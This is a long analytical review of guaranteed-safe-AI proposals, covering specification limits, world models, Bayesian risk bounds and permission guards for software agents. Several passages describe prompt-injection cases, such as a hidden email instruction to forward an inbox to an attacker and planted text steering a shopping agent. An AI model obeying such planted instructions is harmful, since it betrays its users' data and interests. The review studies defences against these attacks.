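Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short summary of ongoing work at the University of Cambridge, treats harm as a random variable O. The specification's verdict is another variable, I. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain one is whether a case is harmful before seeing the verdict, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young claims that whenever H(O) is greater than zero:

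I(O; I) < H(O)

A positive H(O) is not enough to prove that a specification never captures everything about harm. If half of all cases are harmful and a specification gives the right verdict on every case, H(O) and I(O; I) are both 1 bit. Young uses the data processing inequality, by which processing data can't add information about its source, but this shows only that I(O; I) is at most H(O).

To get "less than", Young also assumes that harm is external to the specification, meaning that harm contains some information the specification lacks. The proof sketch in the longer *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) depends on the same assumption. The theorem is correct under this assumption, but the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. Someone who believes that a specification could capture harm in a particular domain has no reason to accept the assumption.

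A specification can also be incomplete in Young's sense and still be safe. Suppose again that half of all cases are harmful, and compare two specifications.

| Specification | Information about harm | Harmful share of permitted cases | Harmless cases forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 99% of harmful and 99% of harmless cases | 0.92 bits | 1% | 1% |
| Forbids every harmful case and half of the harmless ones | 0.31 bits | 0% | 50% |

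The second specification contains far less information about harm, but it never permits harm. The first scores better on the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), which Young proposes as a measure of how well an AI system is aligned. The second is better for guaranteeing safety, although it also rules out half of the harmless actions. The sceptics would have to show that such caution always rules out too much in open domains, and the inequality has no bearing on that.

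Another of Young's results, in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025), concerns ambiguous words. In Young's example, an AI system has to be helpful, honest and protective of privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. Some combinations of meanings conflict. If "helpful" means doing what users ask, "privacy" can't mean keeping no record of the conversation, because the system needs the record to answer. Five of the eight combinations satisfy the constraints.

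With n terms there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But this result concerns the worst case, and finding an answer is much harder than checking one. If an AI system proposes a combination, a simple program can check it against each constraint. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same difference when an untrusted system finds a proof and a small checker confirms it. A consistent reading may also be the wrong one, a problem the theorem doesn't cover.

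*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the kind of result Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The paper proves that if an AI system is accurate at judging whether programs ever enter a harmful state, and people trust it to be accurate, it can't be a human-level reasoner about that question. The result covers programs that call the AI system while they run and can then do the opposite of what it predicts.

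This sets a limit on judging arbitrary programs, but a developer doesn't have to deploy them. The developer can design a program so that a proof is easy to find, and the gatekeeper can reject any program that lacks one. It will also reject some safe programs, which is a drawback, but the proofs it accepts are still valid.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the most direct support for the premise about length. It claims that a truly safe policy needs more incompressible information than any feasible neural network can store for safety rules. Incompressible information is what remains after one has written something in the shortest possible way. However, the proof sketch starts from the fourth premise itself, by stating that real-world safety consists of many independent, arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, which are largely incompressible.

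*The Alignment Trap* also includes a theorem that if exactly one of N possible behaviours is safe, safe behaviour makes up only 1/N of the total. The tank does not meet this condition. Its safety requirement fixes what the controller does at 70 degrees and above, but leaves it free to heat or not at lower temperatures, so many different controllers are safe. None of these theorems establishes the sceptical argument without assuming one of its disputed premises, so the argument has to rest on evidence about particular domains.

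### The grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if someone could build it. Like their grades of specification, the ranking does not account for length. The last column of the table adds what people would have to read for each model.

| Level | World model | What people would read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | Nothing |
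| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Test results |
| 2 | A network that generates causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote | A sample of the models |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, perhaps written with AI help, which experts audit in full | All of the models |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws, the starting conditions and the link between physics and everyday terms |
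| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Only the specification |

The rule that the tank's controller leaves the heater off at readings of 70 or more is at level 5, because it holds whatever the water does. A single system can also combine levels, for instance if engineers treat its sensors far more rigorously than its dealings with people.

Level 4 seems to answer the fourth premise, because the fundamental laws of physics are short. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that their known gaps, such as quantum gravity, don't matter for today's AI systems. A proof would also have to show that the system never leaves those domains. If this approach worked, a reviewer could skip reading the models between particles and power stations, as a user of CompCert can skip reading its intermediate languages.

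The reviewer would still have to approve the link between physics and everyday terms. For the tank, this link is a definition of which arrangements of particles count as water at 75 degrees. Physicists can supply that definition, but nobody has defined a healthy patient in terms of particles. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the computation to be immense. They suggest doing it in stages, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. Engineers, however, often measure the strength of a steel beam instead of deriving it from its atoms, and the reviewer would then have to ask again whether the measured value holds everywhere.

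For domains full of people, this leaves level 3, where experts have to read everything, and level 2, where they test the generator instead.

### The case for going ahead anyway

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker when the model is less reliable. This answers the complaint that proofs claim too much. A weather model can allow any temperature from 5 to 15 degrees, and a proof about a heating system can cover the whole range. But modelers can only include the uncertainty they know about. The tank's model could allow for an unusually powerful heater, but it would allow for a fire only if someone had thought of fires.

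Another reply is that the AI systems people fear most, those that could escape human control, would probably have to carry out complicated plans reliably. They could do this only if the world were predictable enough, and in that case a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

The reply somewhat weakens the claim that chaos makes all prediction hopeless, but it doesn't show that people could read the model, because the AI system's predictions might depend on billions of weights. Planning also takes less knowledge than proving safety. A burglar can try windows until one opens, while an owner who wants to prove that the house is secure has to check them all. An AI system can also do damage by accident, which requires no prediction.

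Their broadest reply is again that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

Hatfield-Dodds accepts that assumptions are unavoidable but doubts that a formal model is the best place for them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes difficult gaps between the properties people want and a system's specification, between the specification and its implementation, and between the implementation and reality. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. These are his personal views, and he supports formal verification as one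 of a varied set of methods.

Threat modelling, like a world model, misses the fire if nobody thinks of it. A formal model's one advantage is that a computer can work through its consequences far more thoroughly than people can. In the ACAS X comparison, the computer found cases where the advice left no time for a correction, although the model's assumptions were few and ordinary. This advantage disappears if the danger lies outside the model. The extra effort of building a formal model is therefore more worthwhile where accidents come mostly from overlooked combinations of known causes than where they come mostly from unknown causes. Overlooked combinations are common in aviation, but nobody has good data on which kind of accident is more common for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

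### Where the error rate comes from

The bound used earlier for the tank, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how an unreliable model weakens a proof that covers n steps. Suppose ε, the highest probability that the model is wrong in any one step, is 1 in a million:

- Over 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.90.
- Over a million steps, it is about 0.37.

If the system takes one step a second, 100,000 steps take about 28 hours and a million take less than 12 days. At that rate, a bound of 0.99 over a year would require ε to be about 1 in 3 billion. The real safety record may be much better than these lower bounds, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

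The formula does not determine ε. One way to estimate it is by observation. If the model's predictions hold in N independent trials without failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million steps, or about five weeks at one a second. Supporting 1 in 3 billion takes roughly 300 years. An owner could instead run 300 identical systems for a year, but they might all miss the same rare event.

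Such a figure is also a test result, and it holds only while conditions stay the same. Proof was supposed to give more assurance than testing. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the model's past record becomes as unreliable a guide to future performance as the car's own record.

A second difficulty is that ε has to hold at every step, whatever has happened before and whatever the AI system does. If training rewards the system for cheap plans, and plans look cheapest where the model leaves out a cost, the system will visit those situations more often than the old controller did. The failure rate under the old controller then underestimates the rate under the new one. Errors from a missing cause are also systematic. A model that leaves out groundwater may be right every day until the factory starts to use solvent, and wrong every day after that.

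Experts could estimate the number where data can't supply it, as they do for some nuclear accidents. But the guarantee would then be only as good as their guess, even if the proof is rigorous.

If monitors detect nine out of ten failures of the model early enough for a backup to take over, the effective rate drops from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, and the bound over a million steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their plans, as does Ammann. But a monitor can check the model only against what it measures. It would detect an unexpected jump in electricity demand within seconds, but might miss a slow solvent leak for years.

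Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down safely unless it passes verification again. This makes the proof easier because it covers fewer steps, but it doesn't by itself improve the long-run figure. Ten periods of 100,000 steps, each with a bound of 0.90, still give 0.37 over the million steps. The long-run benefit is that people can correct the model with new data between periods.

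### A fixed language for models that grow

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is an obvious challenge to anyone who wants to write a formal model of the world. Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods that use more computing power beat methods that rely on knowledge people build in by hand. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that let a machine find the world's complexity for itself.

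Dalrymple accepts this, but distinguishes an ontology from a meta-ontology. An ontology, such as Cyc, is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them, and Dalrymple doesn't want ARIA to write another. He wants the programme to settle on a meta-ontology, a general language in which people and AI systems can write and combine many models. Differential equations are an example, because scientists use them to describe both planets and epidemics though they are not specific to either subject.

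The models can then grow as people learn more, while the language stays the same. Dalrymple's examples show why the models must also fit together. A lockdown during an epidemic changes when people use electricity, so a model of the grid may need input from a model of the epidemic. Vaccine research changes the epidemic, so the epidemic model may need input from a model of that research. If the three models used incompatible languages, somebody would have to rewrite them before proving anything about the combined system.

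Ammann keeps this aim in the 2026 thesis and compares it to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases. Codd gave a small set of operations for storing and combining any tables, without saying what a company should store. Ammann also plans to store models as structured objects instead of text files, so that people and AI systems can query very large ones.

This is a good answer to Sutton on how the models get written, but it makes the fifth premise more important, because the models may become very long. One objection to that premise is that people already rely on databases that nobody reads in full. A bank's database can have a billion rows. The bank's staff rely on general rules, such as a rule that every transfer leaves one account and enters another, and they look up individual rows when a customer complains. Specialists also divide up the work of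 maintaining laws and scientific knowledge that no individual could read in full.

Most of the rules that a computer can check automatically in a world model are about consistency. A checker can confirm that two models use the same unit for electricity demand, but not that a lockdown reduces demand by the stated amount. Bank customers also find many of their bank's mistakes by reading their statements, whereas a world model has no comparable group of people to report a missing cause of harm before an accident.

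Dividing the work has a related weakness. An epidemiologist can approve the epidemic model and an engineer the grid model, but neither may have the expertise to judge how one affects the other. Assume-guarantee reasoning helps when people have identified every interaction between the parts, but in an open domain they may miss some.

### Learning many theories instead of writing one

Yoshua Bengio, one of the framework's co-authors, has proposed an alternative in which an AI system would learn a probability distribution over many theories of the world and use it to judge whether an action is too risky. This approach doesn't need a single model that people have read. In 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop such a system, called Scientist AI.

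The method starts from Bayes' rule. Each theory T has a prior probability P(T), its weight before the system sees any data. After the system sees data D, T's weight becomes proportional to P(T) multiplied by the probability of D under T. This shifts weight toward the theories that predicted the data better.

The exact calculation is usually impossible because there are too many theories. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a neural network can instead learn to produce theories with roughly the right frequencies, and that its accuracy should improve with size and training. They suggest favouring theories that the system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so people can inspect some of them. Such a model is at level 2 on their scale, or level 4 if it passes further checks.

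An average over the theories could hide a serious danger. Suppose a system is deciding whether to approve a new drug and considers 1,000 theories with equal prior weights. After it sees the data, the weights are as follows.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5% | 1 in a million |
| B | 2% | 30% |
| The other 998 together | 0.5%, none with more than 1 in 100,000 | various |

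Theory B adds only 0.6 percentage points to the average risk, but if B is true, the real risk is 30 per cent. A cautious system would therefore use the highest risk among the theories that are still plausible. Bengio and colleagues published bounds of this kind in 2024 and proposed using them to block dangerous actions.

To make this precise, one has to say how small a theory's weight must be before the system can ignore it. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory, and w its weight after the data. Let L(D) be the probability that the true theory gives to the data, and M(D) the average of that probability over all theories, using their prior weights. By Bayes' rule:

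w = p × L(D) / M(D)

Now take the average of 1/w over all the data that the true theory could produce. Each possible D has probability L(D), so L(D) cancels:

Σ L(D) × M(D) / (p × L(D)) = Σ M(D) / p ≤ 1/p

A positive quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. So for any small number δ, the weight of the true theory falls below δp with probability at most δ. A standard result, Ville's inequality, extends this to the whole period in which data arrive. The bound follows:

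With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm ≤ the highest risk under any theory with weight at least δp.

In the drug example, p is 1 in 1,000. If δ is 1 per cent, the system must consider every theory with a weight of at least 1 in 100,000. That includes B, so the bound is 30 per cent and the system blocks the drug. If A is true, the system has blocked a safe drug, though more data would eventually reduce B's weight enough that the system no longer has to consider it.

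The result doesn't require the data to be independent, which is important for an AI system that changes its surroundings. But it does make strong assumptions. The true theory has to be among those considered, and somebody has to know a lower limit for its prior weight. Each theory also has to specify which outcomes count as harm, so harm still has to be defined, which is difficult. The bound applies to exact weights, while a real system would have a neural network's estimates of them. If the network wrongly estimated B's weight as zero, the warning would disappear.

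The length of a theory matters here too, although nobody has to read it. A common prior assigns a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ to a theory n bits long. A true theory of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text, would then start with a weight of roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. To be sure of including the true theory, the system would also have to consider an enormous number of false ones.

Data can eliminate false theories that mispredict ordinary events. But a theory that agrees with the true theory about everything seen so far, and differs only in predicting that a new action causes a disaster, loses no weight relative to the true one. The system will keep blocking that action, because the only direct test is to try it. To permit the action, people would have to raise the threshold or reduce the theory's prior weight, and they would need to know something about the theory to justify either change.

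## Limiting an AI agent's actions instead of their consequences

A bank may let a new clerk pay out up to £500 without a second signature. It can state and enforce this rule without predicting what customers will do with the money. Some researchers want to limit AI systems in the same way. They would specify only what may pass between the system and the world, such as a payment, a login or a command to a machine. Developers could make the system as general as they like, and the specification would not have to describe the world.

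Suppose that every request from the AI system has to go through a small program, the guard, which passes or refuses it. Let h be the record of everything that has gone through so far, and A(h) the set of requests that the rule permits next. The guarantee is then:

For every h and every request c: if the guard passes c after h, then c ∈ A(h).

This statement involves neither the AI system nor the world, so an engineer can prove it from the guard's code alone. It belongs at level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, where a specification holds in every possible world. But whether the probability of harm stays below 1 in 10,000 depends on what happens after c goes through.

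The length of a rule limiting an agent's actions depends on how many kinds of request the agent can make. An airline's booking agent with 16 tools needs rules for 16 kinds of request, however many customers the airline has. But if one of those tools can run any command on a computer, each request to that tool is a program, and limiting what it does would require a model of everything the computer can reach. Every request must also pass through the guard that checks it against the rules, and this requirement is part of the trusted base.

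### Credentials and chips

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification. They want secure hardware to check compliance before a device acts. They propose starting with requirements that are easy to write down, and don't claim to know how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

One such specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It can be written in one line, plus a definition of "valid", and it covers every attacker regardless of skill or motive. But a badly protected system can also meet it. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Anyone who guessed that code would have had valid credentials, so their access would not have violated the specification.

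The owner really wants to keep out everyone who is unauthorised, but strictly this can't be proved, because somebody could guess even a good key. This is a problem for another of their arguments. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must be broken by some course of events, and they warn that a capable enough AI system may find it. But a possible attack can still have almost no chance of success, since the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

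The rules Tegmark and Omohundro propose for AI chips are just as short. A program could carry an expiry date, after which the chip refuses to run it. A chip could work only inside a set area, or only while it keeps receiving digital tokens, which a regulator can stop issuing. In each case the guard checks a date, a position or a token against a limit. It is harder for a reviewer to judge whether someone could alter the clock, fake the position signal or open the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

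### The DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesis machines are a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro say they should not operate without a proof of safety. This could mean proving that a machine never makes a listed sequence, or that no sequence it makes causes more than a set amount of harm.

Orders and list entries are both strings of letters, so the guard only has to compare them to enforce the ban. A programmer can verify the guard's code without knowing any biology, and the code is the same length whether the list has ten entries or a million.

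The limit on harm takes one line too, but whether an order meets it depends on what living cells do with the molecule and how a human body responds. The full specification would therefore have to include a model of biology.

To cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, the owner could let the machine make only sequences that biologists have already approved. This rule is equally easy to check, but it would stop a laboratory from making anything new. The owner could instead require a licensed reviewer's digital signature on each order. The guard can check a signature in a few lines of code, but only because the reviewer decides whether the sequence is dangerous, so the reviewer's judgement becomes part of the trusted base.

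### Permission rules for software agents

Most recent work on such rules concerns software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to send an email or change a patient's record. A tool call consists of a name and arguments, so a guard can check it much more easily than free text.

Developers often just put the rules in the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against relying on it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that language models don't reliably keep to an explicit list of permitted tools.

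Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services released as open source, is one way to write rules for a guard. As *AutoCedar* (2026) describes it, each rule permits or forbids an action by someone on something, with optional conditions. In simplified notation, a rule for the airline might read:

forbid (agent, cancel, ticket) unless ticket.owner = customer

A separate schema lists the kinds of people, actions and things that the rules may mention. A reviewer has to read both.

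In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to do what a certain email says. The agent reads the email and finds a request to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. By then the agent has four rules, which allow it to search for the original email, look up the user's Slack name, read the latest 20 emails, and send Slack messages to that user only. No rule permits sending email, so the guard blocks the attempt to forward the inbox.

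The rules have to change during the task, because at first nobody knows what requests the email contains. For each change that the language model proposes, a solver searches for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If the solver finds one, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically. A hidden instruction therefore can't add a permission unnoticed, even if the language model that writes the rules follows it.

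The researchers tested this on two collections of simulated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent in one and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent in the other, and the agents remained about as useful. In both tests, however, they simulated a careless user who approves every new permission, so the solver's check blocked nothing. These results therefore depend on how well a language model writes rules, not on the theorem. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attack in the first collection succeeded.

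### What the rules prevented, and at what cost

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined written policies for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Language models wrote the medical policy, which has 88 requirements. Together, the three policies had 126 requirements that an agent's behaviour could meet or break. The researchers judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of these (74 per cent), and all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer owns the ticket.

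They then ran the agents with and without a guard. The third column gives the share of tasks in which an unguarded agent broke at least one rule the guard could have checked.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Rule broken without guard | Completed without guard | Completed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
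| Medical, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical with hostile users, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The guard refuses every call that breaks one of its rules, so the third column would always be zero with the guard on. That zero would not cover violations of rules the guard can't check, and for the medical assistant the researchers had programmed only 23 of the 57 relevant requirements.

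The completion rates are more surprising, since people often expect such restrictions to make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because the agent learns which rule it broke and can try something else. The airline gains are small enough to be due to chance. Newer models would probably break fewer rules unaided, since GPT-5 broke fewer than GPT-4o.

Narrowing the interface reduced rule-breaking even without a guard. When the medical agent had two general tools that could send almost any request to the records system, it broke a rule in 39 per cent of ordinary tasks. With eight specific tools instead, it did so in 23 per cent, the figure shown in the table.

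Rules can also be far too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the same 88 requirements into Cedar, then applied the resulting rules to recordings of the medical agent. With the eight specific tools and no guard, the agent tried to change a record in 84 of the ordinary tasks, and the Cedar rules blocked it in 79 of those tasks. None of these tasks included an attempt to make the agent misbehave, and a rule forbidding all changes would have blocked it in all 84, yet the paper presents the result as evidence of better coverage.

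Two of the rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before it changes anything. A live agent might have done this after a call was blocked, but the test used recordings, which can't react. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under the rules, and they warn that developers switch off protection that interferes too often.

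*NOMOS* (2026) reports that a guard made of ordinary code takes microseconds per check. Using a second language model for the checks instead added 347 calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and made the average conversation 74 per cent longer in time.

### Harm that breaks no rule

Shi and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. For example, a seller could plant text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the seller's product among several valid ones, and every call in the purchase would be permitted. In the Slack example, the rules set who receives the message but not its content, so a false summary would go through.

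Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. Suppose refunds above $50 require approval, and an agent gives one customer ten refunds of $50. The customer gets $500 without any approval. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but the guard would need a record of earlier refunds. Cedar keeps no such record itself when it evaluates a request, which Mondl and colleagues name as a limitation for agents that work in many steps.

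*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a guard that does keep a history, including which messages and tool results influenced each action. One rule can then stop private data from leaving the organisation, even if the agent is allowed to read the data and send email. Such rules still concern only actions, because the history is the guard's own record, the h in the formula. But people have to think of each harmful combination in advance. And if the customer opens ten accounts, the limit on refunds works only if the guard can link them to the same person, which requires information about the world.

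Words like "confidential" raise the same difficulty. Whether a document is confidential may depend on a contract, who is asking and what newspapers have already printed. Hong and colleagues found that in one set of test tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse one question as a breach of privacy but answer an almost identical one. They could not find a single rule that fitted both.

A company can define "confidential" as "labelled confidential", which keeps the rule short but leaves the judgement to whoever labels the documents. Or it can ask a language model whether a document is confidential. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the code of a policy but uses a language model to supply the facts that the code checks. *ActGov* (2026) limits the model to narrow questions with a fixed set of answers, such as where an argument of a tool call came from. In both systems, the model's answer works like a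 neural predicate, and the proof covers only what the guard does with that answer.

A more precise rule can sometimes replace a vague one. The airline's policy lets the agent offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A guard can check that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Other gaps are easier to fill. The researchers left out ten medical rules because they lacked the expertise, for instance to say which dosage units suit which drug. A pharmacist could list those units in a table.

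All of this evidence comes from agents with a limited job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests, including 55 for general-purpose agents, and none of the 55 included checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks. A permission rule doesn't require a model of the world, but the people writing it still need to know which actions are dangerous, and they often don't know this in an open domain.

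### Partial guarantees in layers

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work on proofs can begin before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans", because requirements that are easy to specify, especially in cybersecurity, already prevent a great deal of harm. They also propose combining several safeguards. For example, to stop a terrorist group from using AI to make and spread a virus, they propose separate checks on the program that designs molecules, the chips that run it, the synthesis machine and the drones, so that the group would have to get past all of them.

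Another layer of protection adds less if it fails in the same cases as the existing ones. The results from Shi and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their rules cut successful attacks on GPT-4o by a factor of 40. For Claude Sonnet 4, which is more resistant to such attacks to begin with, the rules cut the success rate from 6.8 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a factor of about 14. If the rules had worked as well for Claude as for GPT-4o, the rate would have fallen to about 0.17 per cent. With rates this low, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that attacks that work on the agent tend to work on the language model that writes its rules.

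## Reviewing specifications written by AI systems

Permission rules stay short because they leave out most of the world. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect specifications to be long when a guarantee has to cover outcomes, and they want AI systems to help people write and check them. In the 2026 revision of ARIA's thesis, Ammann describes tools that would show a human reviewer edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and ARIA funds work on such tools. The hope is that a small team could then audit what a much larger group of AI agents produces. That would answer the fifth premise of the case against the framework, that people can't reliably audit a long text.

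### What somebody meant

Suppose a hospital wants a guarantee about a pump that gives patients a painkiller. A doctor writes, "The pump must never give more than 10 milligrams in an hour." An AI system turns this into formula A:

A: for every whole hour k, the total dose from k:00 until (k + 1):00 is at most 10 mg.

The formula looks like the doctor's sentence, and a verifier could prove that the pump's software meets it. But the software could still give 10 milligrams at 8:59 and another 10 at 9:01.

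In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) defines intent formalisation as turning what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. In a related task, autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary language into formal statements. Lahiri separates the two because autoformalisation starts from a complete text, such as a textbook theorem, while a user's request usually leaves things out. For example, the request "remove duplicates" doesn't settle whether the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4.

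Lahiri considers validation the main bottleneck. Engineers can test a program against its specification, but only the user knows whether the specification is right. A specification can be too loose or too strict, and formula A is both. If the pump gives one patient 6 milligrams at 8:10 and another patient 6 milligrams at 8:40, the total for that hour is 12 milligrams, so the formula forbids a harmless use.

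### Five ways to check a formula

A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, can look for counterexamples. If a reviewer used it to find the permitted schedule with the most painkiller in any ten-minute period, it would return the doses at 8:59 and 9:01. A nurse can reject that schedule in seconds without reading the formula. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of checking ten-minute periods.

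Comparing two candidate specifications removes some of the guesswork. Suppose a second AI system, working separately, writes formula B:

B: for every time t, the total dose from t until 60 minutes later is at most 10 mg.

The solver now only has to find a schedule on which A and B disagree, and it will find one like the doses at 8:59 and 9:01. The nurse's answer rules out A. If the solver instead proves that two formulas always agree, the reviewer needs to read only one of them. But they may agree because both leave out the same thing, just as A and B both leave out painkiller that a nurse injects by hand.

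TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri helped develop, works in a similar way. It generates several candidate programs from one request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. However, the tasks were short benchmark problems. The developers were also judging programs, which can be run, unlike most specifications of the physical world.

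Another method is to translate the formula back into ordinary language. An AI system that hasn't seen the doctor's sentence might describe A as "between each full hour and the next, the pump gives at most 10 milligrams". A careful reader could notice "each full hour" and catch the mistake. But if the system writes "at most 10 milligrams an hour", the reader can't see the mistake from the explanation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes two safeguards for people who can't read temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. A language model matches each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and another tool draws the formula as a timeline. On a timeline, the nurse could see that the window runs from 8:00 to 9:00 and doesn't move.

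Deliberate errors can test both a specification and its reviewers. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of programming tasks, includes a function that removes one item from a list. Removing the third item from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. The researchers change this answer to 1, 2, 4; to 2, 2, 4, 5; and to 1, 2, 4, 4. Each wrong answer breaks a different line of the specification, so a version that lacks one of those lines will accept a wrong answer.

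Lahiri describes an error that this method exposed in a specification GPT-4 had written for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, but it didn't require every common element to appear in the result. An empty result would therefore always satisfy it, even when the lists have elements in common.

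One can also check the tests by deliberately adding errors to the specification. If changing the pump's limit from 10 to 100 milligrams doesn't alter any test result, the tests lack a case near the limit. Planting such errors also measures how well people review. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 16 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors, and about 4 remain. However, most people will notice a tenfold change in a dose more easily than the difference between A and B, so more than 4 probably remain.

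Finally, specialists can divide the review of a long specification. A pharmacist can approve the 10-milligram limit, an engineer can check the pump's clock, and a nurse can say which doses the limit should cover. All three could still miss that the limit leaves out painkiller injected by hand, if the pharmacist assumes that "dose" covers every source but the engineer's definition covers only the pump. Somebody therefore has to review the definitions that several parts share.

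Errors in shared definitions also spread. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that translated textbook logic into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An agent that inherited a wrong statement often built a workaround instead of repairing it, and later agents built on the workaround. A human expert could trace which statements depended on which, correct the original mistake and have the agents redo everything that followed from it. Reviewers of a long specification could use a similar record of dependencies to decide which definitions to read first.

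### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks for AI-written code show that these methods would have to catch many errors. Ye and colleagues gave language models 189 tasks described in ordinary language and asked for specifications in Lean. The reference specifications have a median length of four lines. The best model in the 2025 test, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 52.3 per cent of the tasks, writing a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict.

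*CLEVER* (2025) is a stricter benchmark of 161 tasks. For each task, a model has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original tests, no model completed more than one task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark, and the best completed 59 tasks.

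Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the mistake was a slip in using Lean, most often writing "P and Q" for "if P then Q". In the pump's specification, this would turn "if the patient weighs less than 20 kilograms, the pump gives at most 2 milligrams" into a claim that every patient weighs less than 20 kilograms, which no pump could satisfy.

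In a further 13 tasks, the description allowed two reasonable readings and the reference contained only one of them.

The AI systems did better than the people who had written the references. In its best single run, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 157 of the 161 tasks. Claude itself judged which specifications were acceptable, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgements and found them reliable. The result is good evidence that AI systems can now formalise clear descriptions of short functions, though a description of a hospital is rarely as clear.

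The proofs were a poor guide to whether a specification was right. The agents based on Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed references, respectively. Comparing specifications exposed many more flaws than trying to write a program and prove it correct.

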